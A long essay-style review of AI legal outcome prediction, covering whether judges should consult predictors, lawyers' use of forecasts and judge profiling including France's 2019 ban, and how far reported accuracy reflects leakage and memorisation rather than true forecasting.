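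In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken take up Giovanni Sartor's question of whether judges should use a predictor if always following it would lead to fewer mistakes than studying each case. They answer that it depends on what courts are for. A bank wants to limit its total losses on loans, so it can sensibly rely on statistics even if it turns down some reliable customers, though each customer wants the bank to look at her own circumstances. Bex and Prakken see no reason in principle to reject predictors if courts should similarly aim to limit their total mistakes, but they think predictions are irrelevant to the judge if courts should aim for justice in the individual case.

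Keeping predictions from judges may mean accepting more wrong decisions. Suppose judges wrongly decide 20 cases in 100, and following a model would reduce that to 10. Each avoided mistake would spare someone an injustice. But people who lose because the model ignored a decisive fact have a special complaint, since a judge who listened to them might have noticed it. Bex and Prakken think most procedural rules support their complaint, because a judge who always followed the prediction would be ignoring the particulars of the case. A judge who only took the prediction into account might lose the reduction in errors. Researchers also can't show that a model makes fewer legal mistakes than judges merely by comparing its predictions with what judges decided.

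### The pressure to agree

Bex and Prakken doubt that judges could easily ignore a prediction they had seen, though in theory they could. They warn that judges who are told to consult a predictor may feel pressure to accept its answer as the legally correct one, and may think less hard about the case.

Chief Justice John Roberts expressed a similar worry on 17 March 2026, in a public conversation at Rice University. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts* (2026), he suggested that judges will need a "great deal of courage" to disagree with what AI says, and called courage an "overlooked virtue of a judge". Stiglitz thinks Roberts meant ruling against a confident prediction of who will win, but the blog's account covers any disagreement with AI.

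Rice University's *Inside the court* reports that, at the same event, Roberts told people considering law school that AI would do much of the research, and that it makes mistakes "but so do young lawyers", so he wasn't rejecting AI in legal work. His worry is plausible because the losing side can cite a forecast that favored it. If a model gave the company a 95% chance of winning and the judge finds for Pattie, the judge may feel she has to explain why she disagreed with the model as well as why Pattie should win. But the remark is one experienced judge's expectation, and only experiments can measure how far judges defer to predictions.

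### Prediction as a second opinion

The best reply is that judges already use similar information. They consult sentencing guidelines, look up typical awards for an injury and ask colleagues what they would do. Bex and Prakken accept that judges have always looked at their colleagues' decisions in similar cases, with good reason. If most colleagues would rule one way, that is some evidence that the ruling is right, and a predictor could be a quick way to estimate how they would rule.

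Judges sometimes have to predict. When a US federal judge applies state law and the state's highest court has not settled the point, she has to work out how that court would probably rule. Galli and Sartor count prediction among the basic skills of judges as well as practitioners and scholars. Hart's distinction still holds, because the federal judge is predicting another court's ruling and does so by weighing legal materials. But the example shows that a judge can use a prediction without giving up her role.

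A bare percentage differs from a colleague's advice or a guideline because it comes with no reasoning or rule that anyone can challenge. A colleague can explain why she would rule a certain way, and the judge can point out a fact she missed. An official body adopts and publishes guidelines, so a lawyer can argue that they don't fit the case.

A more modest proposal is to use prediction only as a warning. The judge would write her decision first, and the software would then flag it if similar cases usually came out the other way. Suppose she decides 100 cases and gets 10 wrong, and a model picks the right side 80% of the time, regardless of whether she is right. Its prediction would differ from her decision in 8 of the 10 wrong cases, but also in 18 of the 90 right ones. If she reconsidered all 26 and changed only the 8 mistakes, she would be left with 2 errors. If she switched to the model's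 answer every time, she would have 20 errors, twice as many as before.

So a warning can be useful even if it is usually wrong, provided the judge treats it as a reason to reread the file, not to change her mind. The example also assumes that the model identifies the right result 80% of the time, which is generous because its developers can usually show only that it matches past decisions.

Medvedeva and McBride argue that judges should neither decide cases with such systems nor have to check their drafts against the output. A compulsory check would make disagreement with the system visible, and a judge with a heavy caseload would have an incentive to avoid disagreeing. This objection is weaker for a check that judges can choose to run privately, though the pressure Roberts described could still affect them.

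### Tools that show reasons or past cases

Bex and Prakken don't rule out software that can produce explanations for its predictions. They say that a model that relies on facts about the court or the judge can't provide a legal reason for its answer. Nor can models that find word patterns in European Court of Human Rights judgments, because nobody can tell whether the patterns reflect legal grounds. Systems built on legally relevant factors have a better chance of providing legal reasons. Galli and Sartor describe one such system, HYPO, an early program for trade-secret disputes. It compared a new case with precedents using factors for each side, such as whether competitors could have discovered the information by taking the product apart.

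Later systems of this type were up to 92% accurate on trade-secret cases. But experts have to identify the factors in every precedent, which takes a long time and can introduce their biases. High accuracy also doesn't show that the explanations are good. Bex and Prakken want legal experts to rate the explanations, as medical experts once rated the advice of MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing patients. Researchers should then test whether judges make better decisions with the explanations than without them. In the late 1980s and 1990s, Dutch researchers ran such studies with civil servants who decided benefit claims, but Bex and Prakken found few recent ones.

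On this view, a judge should not rely on a prediction even if the software explains it well. The judge should read the explanation like an article in a law journal and consider only whether its reasoning is sound, giving no weight in the individual case to the software's success rate. A tool that gives reasons can therefore avoid the objection, but the percentage it displays no longer serves any purpose, and a court might as well remove it.

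Language models make this advice more important, because they can write plausible legal reasons for almost any result. Those reasons may have little to do with how the model reached its prediction. That matters less if the judge assesses only the reasoning, but an explanation written to support a predicted winner is likely to underplay the other side's arguments. Asking the software for the best argument on each side, without a prediction, would fit Bex and Prakken's position better.

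Another option is to show the judge similar past cases without a prediction. Reading them and asking whether their reasoning applies is ordinary legal research with a better search engine. But if the screen shows that workers lost eight of the ten most similar cases and she reads no further, she has in effect received a prediction. The software has also chosen which cases count as similar, and Bex and Prakken point out that a list of similar cases is not yet a legal explanation.

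Past outcomes are more relevant in sentencing. Many legal systems expect judges to keep sentences broadly in line with those for comparable offenders, so what other judges imposed is part of the legal question. A judge can consider the range of past sentences without treating the middle of it as correct.

### Can courts keep forecasts out?

A court can refuse to buy a predictor and forbid lawyers to quote forecasts in their briefs, but it would have more trouble stopping a judge from coming across a forecast elsewhere. Josh Blackman, the law professor who launched the Supreme Court prediction league FantasySCOTUS in 2009, used to joke that Justice Anthony Kennedy might check it to see which way to vote. Blackman now writes in The Volokh Conspiracy that anyone can ask an AI agent for a prediction far more accurate than his own algorithm's. Stiglitz has run his model on cases the Supreme Court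 had yet to decide.

A ban would therefore depend partly on judges' self-restraint. It could still prevent the most worrying arrangement, in which a court puts an official forecast in the case file and expects the judge to respond to it. A judge who sees a forecast elsewhere can ask whether she would reach the same result, for the same reasons, without it.

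## The case for restricting prediction even by lawyers and litigants

People who want to restrict private use of legal prediction argue that forecasts can change how the courts work even if judges never see them. A rule that keeps forecasts from judges still lets lawyers use them to decide which disputes reach a judge. If a lawyer turns Pattie away because a model gives her a 30% chance of winning, no judge will consider whether Xavier was an employee.

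Most academics who make this argument ask for disclosure, equal access or better design rather than a ban. France went further in 2019 and made it a crime to profile named judges.

### Treating a judgment as behaviour

*Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* (Pasquale and Cashwell, 2018) compares outcome prediction to forecasting storms from past records. A program with records of 10,000 storm clouds over Lake Ontario might predict the path of the next one better than a meteorologist, without explaining why storms move. An outcome predictor likewise takes in the details of a case and returns a win or a loss. The title refers to the behaviorism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, because the software treats a judge as something that turns inputs into outputs. On this approach, a lawyer only has to find the inputs that usually produce a win, rather than persuade the judge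 that her client is right.

Unlike a weather forecast, a legal prediction can affect what happens, because lawyers choose their cases partly by the odds. Suppose some judges are biased against a certain group of tenants. A model trained on their rulings will correctly give these tenants poor odds, and lawyers who rely on it will turn down even the tenants' good cases. The bias then also harms tenants who would have come before a fair judge, and because their cases never reach court, they have no judgment to appeal. Pasquale and Cashwell warn that prediction can spread bias in this way. Making the model more accurate would not solve the problem, because lawyers will rely more heavily on a model that is usually right.

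Tenants whom lawyers turn away also lose the chance to make their case in court. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, argues that the law exists partly to let ordinary people put their own legal arguments to a court through their lawyers. On that view, a person with a weak case loses something by being turned away, even if the forecast was correct.

Pasquale and Cashwell also worry that lawyers who use a model to write their briefs could add phrases that appeared in successful cases, hoping to influence the judge without her noticing. They doubt that this would be ethical. They also point out that such phrases can be arbitrary. In the 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Aletras and colleagues, the group of words that best predicted decisions on private and family life included "son", "result" and "russian". Anyone who used that model to choose cases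 might favour sons over daughters for no legal reason.

This last criticism is weaker now, because the 2016 model counted short sequences of words and ignored grammar, while current language models can follow the argument of a whole brief. Biased case selection is a concern with both kinds of model.

Pasquale and Cashwell say it would be better if nobody had opened this "Pandora's Box", but they don't propose outlawing the tools. They want jurisdictions to consider rules that would give all parties access to important legal technology. At a minimum, they say, a party that uses prediction during litigation should tell the judge and the other side.

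### A number with legal consequences

Legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2020) explains in *Code-Driven Law* that legal rules attach effects to conditions. If two people make a valid contract of sale, for example, each acquires an obligation to the other. Legal terms such as "reasonable" are open to more than one reading, so people can contest whether a condition applies, and whoever settles the question has to give reasons. Her chapter is about rules written in computer code, but it also helps to show what a forecast lacks. An 80% probability that Xavier is an employee creates no obligation to pay Pattie, and it contains no argument that the company's lawyers could rebut.

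A forecast with no legal force can still change what people do. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, builds on Hildebrandt's work and describes two ways software without legal authority can alter legal results. It can influence what judges write, and it can influence what lawyers and citizens expect, and therefore which contracts they sign and which claims they bring. If Pattie accepts half of what she asked for because of a forecast, the settlement binds her. Hildebrandt's slides *Law, Prediction and Uncertainty* make the same point by adapting a well-known idea from sociology: if machines define a situation as real, it becomes real in its consequences.

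McBride also asks how much say lawyers, judges and citizens will have over the design of these systems. Someone has to choose the training data, the measure of accuracy and the kind of explanation, if any, that users receive. Few clients will know, for example, whether a developer counted settlements as losses.

The argument about influence is strongest against tools that give only a number. A sceptic can reply that all legal advice shapes conduct, including a lawyer's guess, but a client can question a lawyer's reasons, just as a judge can question a colleague's. McBride would not be satisfied by a tool that wrote out its reasons, because she denies that these systems engage in legal reasoning at all. Much of her evidence for that claim concerns GPT-4 and earlier models, so it is a weak guide to current ones. Her account of influence doesn't depend on the claim, since people can act on a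 forecast however the software produced it.

Hildebrandt does not reject prediction outright. She accepted in *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2017) that machine learning may predict the content of the law far better than the older, logic-based systems did. In *Data-Driven Prediction of Judgment*, she proposes building legal protection into the design of such technologies.

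### Models of judges in lawyers' hands

Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues note in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that most legal datasets consist of judgments, so a model trained on them is a model of judges. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges also make law, because their decisions bind later courts. Valvoda and colleagues argue that making law requires moral judgment and accountability to the public, and that current models should not replace judges.

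Valvoda and colleagues find the automation of lawyers less troubling. A lawyer only has to persuade someone else, not decide what the law should be. Her firm is liable for malpractice if it relies on a bad tool, and clients can go to a competitor. They even say that refusing to use language technology in law could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment.

An analysis by Valvoda and colleagues gives lawyers reasons for caution. A common type of model learns from past cases in which each law is marked 1 if the court found a violation and 0 otherwise. The 0 can mean that the court rejected the claim or that nobody made it. An unusual claim may therefore get a low probability partly because few people have tried it, and if lawyers then avoid such claims, the law may develop more slowly. Valvoda and colleagues report significantly better predictions when they separated rejected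 claims from claims that nobody had made.

Tools that search for similar cases may also miss precedents that a lawyer could use to revive a losing argument. Many of these tools learn from the precedents that judges cite, and judges often leave out some that the losing side relied on. Valvoda and colleagues recommend training models on lawyers' briefs as well, which would also let a lawyer test how a particular argument affects her chances.

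Pasquale and Cashwell think bias spreads through lawyers' choice of cases, while Valvoda and colleagues expect competition to limit the effect of any one tool's errors. Which is right depends largely on how different the tools are. A tenant rejected by one of ten law firms may find help at another if the firms use independent models, but not if all ten models make the same mistake. Valvoda and colleagues acknowledge that one or two suppliers might come to dominate the market. McBride reports that by February 2023 at least 14 legal technology companies had announced they were using OpenAI's GPT models, so products with different names may be less independent than they look.

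### Choosing a court by its judges

Judge analytics gives the clearest reason for limits, because parties can use it to avoid a judge who might rule against them. In the United States, plaintiffs can often choose between several courts, and defendants can ask to move the case. Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, note that American courts largely accept this "forum shopping" and rarely examine a party's real motive for seeking a transfer.

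In their example, Court A dismisses 60% of tort cases when defendants ask it to, and Court B dismisses 20%. If each court receives 100 such requests, they dismiss 80 cases in total. Defendants who learn these rates will stay in Court A and try to leave Court B. If every transfer succeeds, and Court A's rate is higher only because its judges are stricter, Court A will dismiss 120 of the 200 cases. Forty more plaintiffs will lose their claims, although neither the facts nor the law has changed.

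But Court B may have dismissed fewer cases because its plaintiffs had stronger claims. In that case, Court A might dismiss only 20 of the 100 cases that arrive from Court B. The total would still be 80, so the defendants would have gained nothing by moving. This selection effect is one reason Engstrom and Gelbach doubt that software can reliably identify the best court. Another is that an accurate forecast can become wrong when people act on it. If a court is known to be fast, many parties will take their cases there and slow it down.

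Engstrom and Gelbach also expected the cost of data to limit these tools. At the federal courts' prices, three documents from each of 20,000 cases would cost about $90,000, and by one estimate the whole archive would cost up to $1 billion. Cost now looks like a weaker barrier, since Pre/Dicta says it has trained on 15 million federal cases. More data alone does not solve the selection problem, because a company still has to work out whether a court's results reflect its judges or its cases.

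Profiling may also affect how judges rule. Suppose a company publishes figures showing that workers win 60% of their cases before one judge and 40% before her colleagues. The difference may exist only because she happened to receive stronger claims. If so, and she wants to look less unusual, she would have to rule against workers who deserve to win. A judge who depends on voters or a minister to stay in office has more reason to worry about such figures than one with a secure post.

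Courts as institutions can respond to forum shopping too. Engstrom and Gelbach describe courts that openly compete for business by offering procedural advantages, a practice that probably contributed to reforms to the rules on where patent cases can be heard. Software that ranks courts could encourage such competition. The patent example does not show that individual judges change their rulings because someone has profiled them, which is plausible but harder to demonstrate.

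Engstrom and Gelbach nevertheless expect American judges to require disclosure rather than Congress to impose a ban, which they think would be very hard to enforce. A judge considering a transfer could require each party to say whether it had used prediction. She could also ask for the forecast for each court, or even for access to the program. She might agree to move a case because it is forecast to finish sooner, which can save both sides money, but not because the defendant is forecast to be more likely to win, which benefits only the defendant.

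Disclosure conflicts with the basic adversarial principle that each side prepares its own case. American law generally lets lawyers keep their preparatory work from their opponents, because lawyers would have less reason to prepare well if the other side could take the results. In *Hickman v. Taylor*, the Supreme Court case behind this rule, Justice Robert Jackson objected to lawyers working with "wits borrowed from the adversary". Engstrom and Gelbach ask whether a machine's output deserves the same protection, especially if only wealthy parties can afford the best machines. When both sides have good tools, Engstrom and Gelbach see little need for judges to intervene, because one side will have an incentive to tell the court why the other wants to move.

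Assigning cases randomly among the courts that can hear them could also remove the advantage without restricting information. Engstrom and Gelbach mention this proposal but think Congress is unlikely to adopt it.

### France's ban on profiling judges

Article 33 of France's Law 2019-222 forbids anyone to reuse data that identifies judges or court clerks if the purpose or effect is to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The ban applies to academics and journalists as well as companies.

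The French ban does not cover all outcome prediction. A French company can estimate a dismissed worker's compensation from her salary and length of service, provided it doesn't use the judge's identity. The company could not sell a product like Pre/Dicta, which relies on facts about the judge. The same article gives the public free electronic access to judgments, and courts normally remove a judge's name only if publishing it would threaten someone's safety or privacy. A reader can therefore usually learn who decided a case but may not compile that judge's record to analyse it.

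The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld the ban on 21 March 2019. It accepted that profiling could harm the justice system by exposing judges to pressure and encouraging litigants to choose courts strategically. It also found that the ban did not distinguish unjustifiably between litigants or deny them a fair procedure. Parliament wrote the rule into the codes that govern the ordinary and administrative courts, so it is a permanent part of French law.

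Engstrom and Gelbach report that supporters of the French legislation warned of the "Ravelization of law", a reference to the American analytics company Ravel Law. They attribute the reaction partly to France's reliance on written codes. Statistics showing that results depend on the judge are more embarrassing in a country where the law is supposed to come from a code than in the United States, where people already expect judges to shape it.

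The ban on profiling judges can keep judge analytics off the market without stopping lawyers from profiling judges themselves. Prosecutors can find a published ranking or a commercial website, but they are unlikely to discover a law firm's private spreadsheet. Language models make private profiling easier, because a lawyer can give a model a hundred judgments by the same judge and ask how that judge tends to rule.

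### Whether researchers should publish predictors

Some critics would extend restrictions to research. In 2020, Kobi Leins and colleagues used a paper on predicting prison terms to ask which uses of language technology are acceptable and who should decide. Valvoda and colleagues cite that work when they describe calls not to publish research aimed at automating sentencing. Leins and colleagues also questioned the collection of legal data, because a dataset may still contain a decision after a higher court has reversed it.

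Dimitrios Tsarapatsanis and Nikolaos Aletras, two of the researchers behind the 2016 European Court study, replied in 2021. They warned that moralism in this area could threaten academic freedom and stressed how much legal and ethical norms differ between countries.

The dispute is difficult partly because the same predicted prison term can help a defence lawyer or influence a judge, and researchers who publish a method can't control how it is used. But publication also helps critics. Pasquale and Cashwell could identify the weaknesses of the 2016 study because it described its data and acknowledged several limitations. Outsiders have much less information when a company keeps its model secret.

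That is a good reason to permit publication, but researchers should still not exaggerate what they have built. Pasquale and Cashwell complain that Aletras and his colleagues did too little to correct news reports that AI might replace judges.

### What a ban would cost

Courts sit in public partly so that people can see how judges use their power. A reporter is allowed to spend a year in a courtroom and write that a judge nearly always sides with landlords. It is hard to see why using software to count the rulings should make her report a crime. Supporters of a ban can reply that software makes it easy to profile every judge in the country, and that crude figures mislead people when judges hear different kinds of cases. But anyone who has the same data and is free to analyse it can publicly correct a misleading figure.

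A ban on analysing judges also makes it harder to expose bias. Chen's test for whether a judge's rulings depend on legally irrelevant facts requires researchers to compare judges' decisions. Pasquale and Cashwell recognise that such analysis can expose bias, but note that an analyst who discovers a bias can sell the finding to lawyers, who may use it to choose cases. A law could allow public research and forbid lawyers to use the results when choosing a court, but it would be almost impossible to enforce, since lawyers can read the research. Legislators have to decide whether exposing biased judges is worth giving litigants some help in avoiding or exploiting them.

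The most practical objection to the French approach is that it leaves knowledge of judges with those who already have it. A large firm that has appeared before a judge hundreds of times can ask its own lawyers how she tends to rule, but someone bringing her first lawsuit can't. Engstrom and Engstrom write in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* that wealthy parties who litigate often already tend to do better than opponents who go to court once, partly because they have easier access to specialists. They add that plaintiffs won 70% of the civil cases that reached judgment in federal court in 1985, but about 40% or less in recent decades. Those figures suggest that legislators should be wary of rules that could further disadvantage occasional litigants, though they don't show that unequal knowledge of judges caused the decline.

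Lifting the ban would not necessarily help these litigants, because large firms can also afford the best software. Courts could reduce the gap by publishing free figures for each judge, adjusted for the kinds of cases she hears. A person without a lawyer would then have some of the information that a large firm gets from experience. But official figures would not relieve the pressure on judges and might increase it, because a judge would find it harder to dismiss her own court's statistics than a company's.

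## Whether the systems really forecast decisions

The value of automated legal prediction to a lawyer depends on whether the software can tell how a court will rule before it rules. In most published studies, researchers did not test this. They gave a model the court's own description of a case, written after the decision, and checked whether the model could identify the decision. Supporters and critics still mostly assume that the software works.

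### Facts that the court wrote afterwards

A published judgment usually has a section setting out the facts, followed by the court's reasons and its order. Researchers can download thousands of judgments, extract the facts sections and train a model to match each one with its result. They then test the model on judgments it has not seen. The facts section does not exist until the case is over, so this is not a fair test of whether the model can forecast decisions.

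Suppose a worker says her employer dismissed her for reporting a safety problem, and the employer says it was for lateness. Before the hearing, her lawyer has two conflicting stories. If the judge believes the employer, the judgment will probably describe the late arrivals in detail and mention the safety report only briefly. A model given this account doesn't have to predict whom the judge will believe, which was the hard part of the case.

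Medvedeva and McBride say the two accounts differ because each side revises its story in response to the other, witnesses may change their evidence at the hearing, and the court has to settle disputes about what happened. They add that the court leaves out facts irrelevant to the legal rules it has decided to apply. The facts section is therefore partly a product of the decision and can reveal the outcome even if it never states who won.

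Medvedeva and McBride surveyed 171 papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that set out to predict court decisions. Only 12 used information that existed before the judgment, as forecasting requires, and only seven of those worked from text. The field's most impressive figures, such as 99% accuracy for French courts and 98% for the European Court of Human Rights, came from the other papers. Part of the trouble is that in machine learning, to "predict" a label only means to assign one, even to something that has already happened. Medvedeva and McBride point out that a lawyer can learn the result of a decided case by reading the judgment.

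Because lopsided base rates can flatter accuracy, researchers often report an F1 score instead. Suppose workers win 30 of 100 claims. A model predicts a win in 40 claims, and 24 of those workers do win. Its precision, the share of predicted wins that were real, is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Its recall, the share of real wins that it found, is 24 out of 30, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.69

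The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. A program that never predicted a win would have an F1 of 0 for wins, despite its 70% accuracy. When a case can end in several ways, researchers often average the F1 scores for each outcome and call the result macro-F1.

In 2021, Medvedeva and another group of colleagues measured how much the facts section of a final judgment helps prediction. The European Court of Human Rights publishes short summaries of some applications, based on the applicant's submissions, long before it decides them. The best model had an F1 of 0.92 with facts from final judgments and 0.64 with these summaries. Leakage may not explain the whole drop. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, the study of the UK Employment Tribunal, notes that early documents can also lack information that later affects the result. But a lawyer advising a client at that stage lacks that information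 too, so 0.64 is the better guide to how much the model could help her.

Other tests on early documents gave similar results. Models given the Court's early summaries were right in 65–75% of cases, depending on the study and the year. In other courts, a model given plaintiffs' claims was right in 67% of cases, and one given complaints was right in 61%. Even the European summaries come too late to help someone decide whether to apply, because the Court writes them only after accepting an application.

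A system can also derive its result from user answers that already contain part of the decision. Medvedeva and McBride describe a system for cases on the right to a fair trial that works through a decision tree, asking the user questions, some of which only a judge can settle.

Researchers still build systems that start from a settled account of the facts. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent that reads a description of a Chinese criminal case, searches statutes and precedents, and names the charge, the relevant law and the prison term. *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides the same task among several agents, which play roles such as clerk, judge and supervisor. Its tests included later cases, whose judgments the model was less likely to have seen, though the system still worked from the facts of each case. Such systems may be useful for choosing a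 charge or sentence once everyone agrees on what happened, but they can't show how well a model would forecast a trial with disputed facts.

### How much the leaked phrases matter

The Employment Tribunal study, which covered 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, tried to measure leakage inside the text. The researchers gave the models a few words describing each claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a short AI-written summary of the facts. An expert read the full judgments for 1,128 test claims and recorded the correct outcomes as win, loss or other. The best model scored a macro-F1 of 0.62. Two doctoral students specialising in employment law scored about 0.51 using the same descriptions and summaries.

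The researchers then checked whether the text of the claims gave away the result. Reviewers found language that hinted at the outcome in 289 of the test claims, about a quarter, and nearly all the trained models did better on those claims. One of the best models worked by counting three-word phrases, which made it easy to inspect. It used 5,000 phrases, and the language model DeepSeek picked out 200 of them that might give away the result, such as "claimant failed to". The researchers removed these 200 phrases in some tests and used only these phrases in another.

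| What was tested | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Phrase-counting model with the full text | 0.62 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases deleted from the test claims | 0.61 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 0.62 |
| Model using only the 200 phrases | 0.56 |
| Human experts | about 0.51 |

A model given only which of the 200 phrases appeared beat the human experts, so a high score on this kind of text is not a sign of legal skill. But the full model's score fell by less than 0.01 when the researchers retrained it without the phrases, which suggests that the summaries contain useful information beyond obvious giveaways.

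Both results are less clear than they look. One of the 200 phrases was "unauthorised deduction from", the start of the usual name for a claim over unpaid wages. A worker could write those words on her claim form at the start of the case, so if such claims often succeed, a model can fairly use that fact. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with DeepSeek on only 53% of them, about what random guessing might achieve on a yes-or-no question. The score of 0.56 may therefore exaggerate how well a model can predict decisions from leakage alone.

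Deleting phrases, however, can't undo the judge's selection of facts. If the judge found a worker's lateness decisive, the summary may dwell on it without containing any telltale phrase to remove. So the retrained model's 0.62 may still be higher than a model could reach with only the worker's claim form and the employer's response. Researchers can rarely get those documents, so nobody has run that test on the tribunal's cases.

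### Forecasts of the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court is easier to study properly, because the briefs, the lower court's ruling and the transcript of oral argument are all public before it decides. People have also been forecasting its cases for years, so models can be compared with human forecasters. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the best players in the FantasySCOTUS league correctly predicted up to 85% of cases.

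The older models are now mainly of historical interest. In the contest over the 2002 term, the six-feature model of Ruger and colleagues predicted 75% of cases correctly, while the experts averaged 59%. Taking the experts' majority vote on each case raised their score to 66%. The 2017 model by Katz and colleagues was right in 70% of cases across almost two centuries. The 2016 study of the European Court by Aletras and colleagues worked from the text of published judgments, so it did not test forecasting.

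Stiglitz ran updated versions of two of these models on the Supreme Court's 2024 term. The Katz model predicted 75% of cases correctly with all its features and 73% with only those available at oral argument. The full set included information about when the Court issued its decision, which nobody has when the argument ends. This is a subtle form of leakage, because a long delay can be a sign that the justices are divided.

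Stiglitz's model, which made its final forecast at the end of oral argument, correctly predicted 74% of the justices' votes and 82% of the cases. The FantasySCOTUS crowd did better on votes, at about 80%, but worse on cases, at 76%. The crowd had an advantage because its members could read commentary and change their forecasts until shortly before the decision.

The model got more cases right with fewer correct votes, which is possible because a forecast can miss some votes and still name the winner. If all nine justices vote to reverse and a model expects two of them to dissent, it gets two votes wrong and the case right. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) gives the opposite example, a forecast that gets most of the votes right but names the wrong winner because its errors include the justices who decide the majority.

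The 82% figure comes from only 56 cases. Stiglitz's model was right in 46 of them, a lead of about three cases over the crowd's 76%. The Court reversed in 41, so always guessing "reverse" would have been right 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of long-run accuracy reasonably consistent with the model's result, runs from about 70% to 90% and includes both the crowd's score and the 73% from always guessing "reverse".

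The model's precision and recall show that its advantage over the simple rule came entirely from nine cases. In those nine, it predicted that the Court would uphold the lower court and was right seven times, while the rule, which predicts reversal, was right twice. In the other 47 cases, both predicted reversal. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the nine cases would get at least seven right about 9% of the time. The result is encouraging, but one term is not enough to establish that the model beats the base rate on cases.

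The votes are stronger evidence, because there were 501 and always guessing "reverse" would have been right for only 65%. But votes in the same case tend to be correlated, so they are weaker evidence than 501 separate cases would be. The model also missed eight of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court's ruling. A party that won in the lower court would most want the model to identify those cases, since it can already expect a loss from the base rate.

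### Judgments a model has already seen

Language models create another form of leakage, because their training data may include the judgment itself, news reports about it and later cases that cite it. A model can then produce the right answer from memory, even if the result has been deleted from the case file. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) reports early experiments in which models had memorised cases, especially widely discussed ones.

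Instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date only partly solves the problem. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, asked three language models to forecast 1,942 past events whose results were already known when the models were trained. They split each model's explanation into claims, checked when each claim first became public, and measured how much it affected the forecast. When the models had only the instruction about the date, 1% to 5% of the reasoning that drove their forecasts relied on later information. When they could also search the web for pages from before the date, the share rose to between 5% and 13%, because some pages had the wrong date or had been edited since.

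Most of those questions had nothing to do with law. Zhang and colleagues expect court cases to be less vulnerable than share prices or basketball salaries, because judges rely heavily on precedents and procedural history that are available in advance. But an average can hide a few famous cases that a model has memorized completely, and researchers tend to choose famous cases.

Tests are safer when they use cases decided after the model's training ended. Stiglitz cites work by Amit Haim and colleagues in which general language models correctly predicted 76–82% of the Supreme Court's 2023-term cases, slightly below the human crowd. That term ended in the middle of 2024, so the training data of any later model might include the decisions. Stiglitz's own model avoids most of this risk because it is built on Llama 3.1, which Meta released before the 2024 term began. However, he used other language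 models to extract information from the briefs. If any of them had been trained on the decisions, hints of the results could have entered his data. This risk is probably small, and his forecasts of undecided cases avoid it.

Stillwell and Harrington tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on the 2025 term. All four models came out before the term opened, so they could not have memorised its decisions. Some of their predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the usual measures overstated how well the models did. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's normal ideological alignment. A model can get many votes right, regardless of the arguments in the briefs, by predicting that the conservative justices will vote together and the liberal justices will oppose them. The four models predicted too many of these splits, particularly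 in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Their makers have since released stronger models, so these results don't show the limit of what language models can now do.

The Court has also decided *Chatrie v. United States*, the phone-location case for which the National Law Review contributors had published forecasts. All three legal AI assistants had predicted that Chatrie would win. The Associated Press, as Feldman recounts, thought after the argument that the justices were inclined to side with the police. The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, as Chatrie had argued. The assistants' predictions were therefore more accurate than the reporters' assessment, although none predicted the 6–3 vote. But this is a single case, and a program that always guessed "reverse" would have made the same prediction.

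The evidence from Europe is less encouraging. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent cases on freedom of expression and tried three sets of instructions. With two of them, the model was right in 77% of cases, the same as if it had always guessed "violation", and with the third it got one more case right. It had considerable help, since it worked from facts that the Court had written, it received a list of the precedents that the Court went on to cite, and some of the judgments may have been in its training data. The study provides no evidence that the model can forecast decisions, though 22 cases are too few to rule out some ability.

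Three law students also compared the model's reasoning with the Court's. The quality of the model's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction was right, with a correlation of 0.08. In one case, Turkish prison authorities had withheld photocopied material from a prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, a practical point that the model missed. A lawyer who judges forecasts by how convincing their explanations are could therefore easily trust the wrong ones.

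### A test that would settle the question

The best test would have forecasters register their predictions in a permanent public record before judgment. At that point, the court would not yet have written its account of the facts, and no model could have memorised the result. Some projects already do this for the Supreme Court. Stiglitz posts live forecasts for the 2025 term, and Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, run with The Economist, invited people to compete against language models on several of that term's most important cases.

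The Supreme Court is a poor guide to ordinary litigation. It chooses its own cases, rarely has to decide which witness is telling the truth, and has the same nine judges in nearly every case. Most people who want a forecast have a dispute in a lower court, where less is on file and the facts are often contested.

Two studies from 2026 come closer to that setting. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026) used the records of 2,533 criminal cases in a mid-sized American city. The model used the court clerk's notes from earlier hearings and details of the charges and the defendant to predict which of 20 events, such as setting bail, a guilty plea or a prison sentence, would happen at the next hearing. Its F1, pooled across all 20 events, was 0.57, compared with 0.18 for random guesses weighted by how often each event occurs.

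The model made real forecasts, because its input excluded the notes from the hearing it was predicting. But the scoring method supplied the number of events to predict at each hearing, which Rosen and Culotta acknowledge inflated the result. The most common event was a postponement, and a forecast of one does little to help a defendant decide whether to plead guilty.

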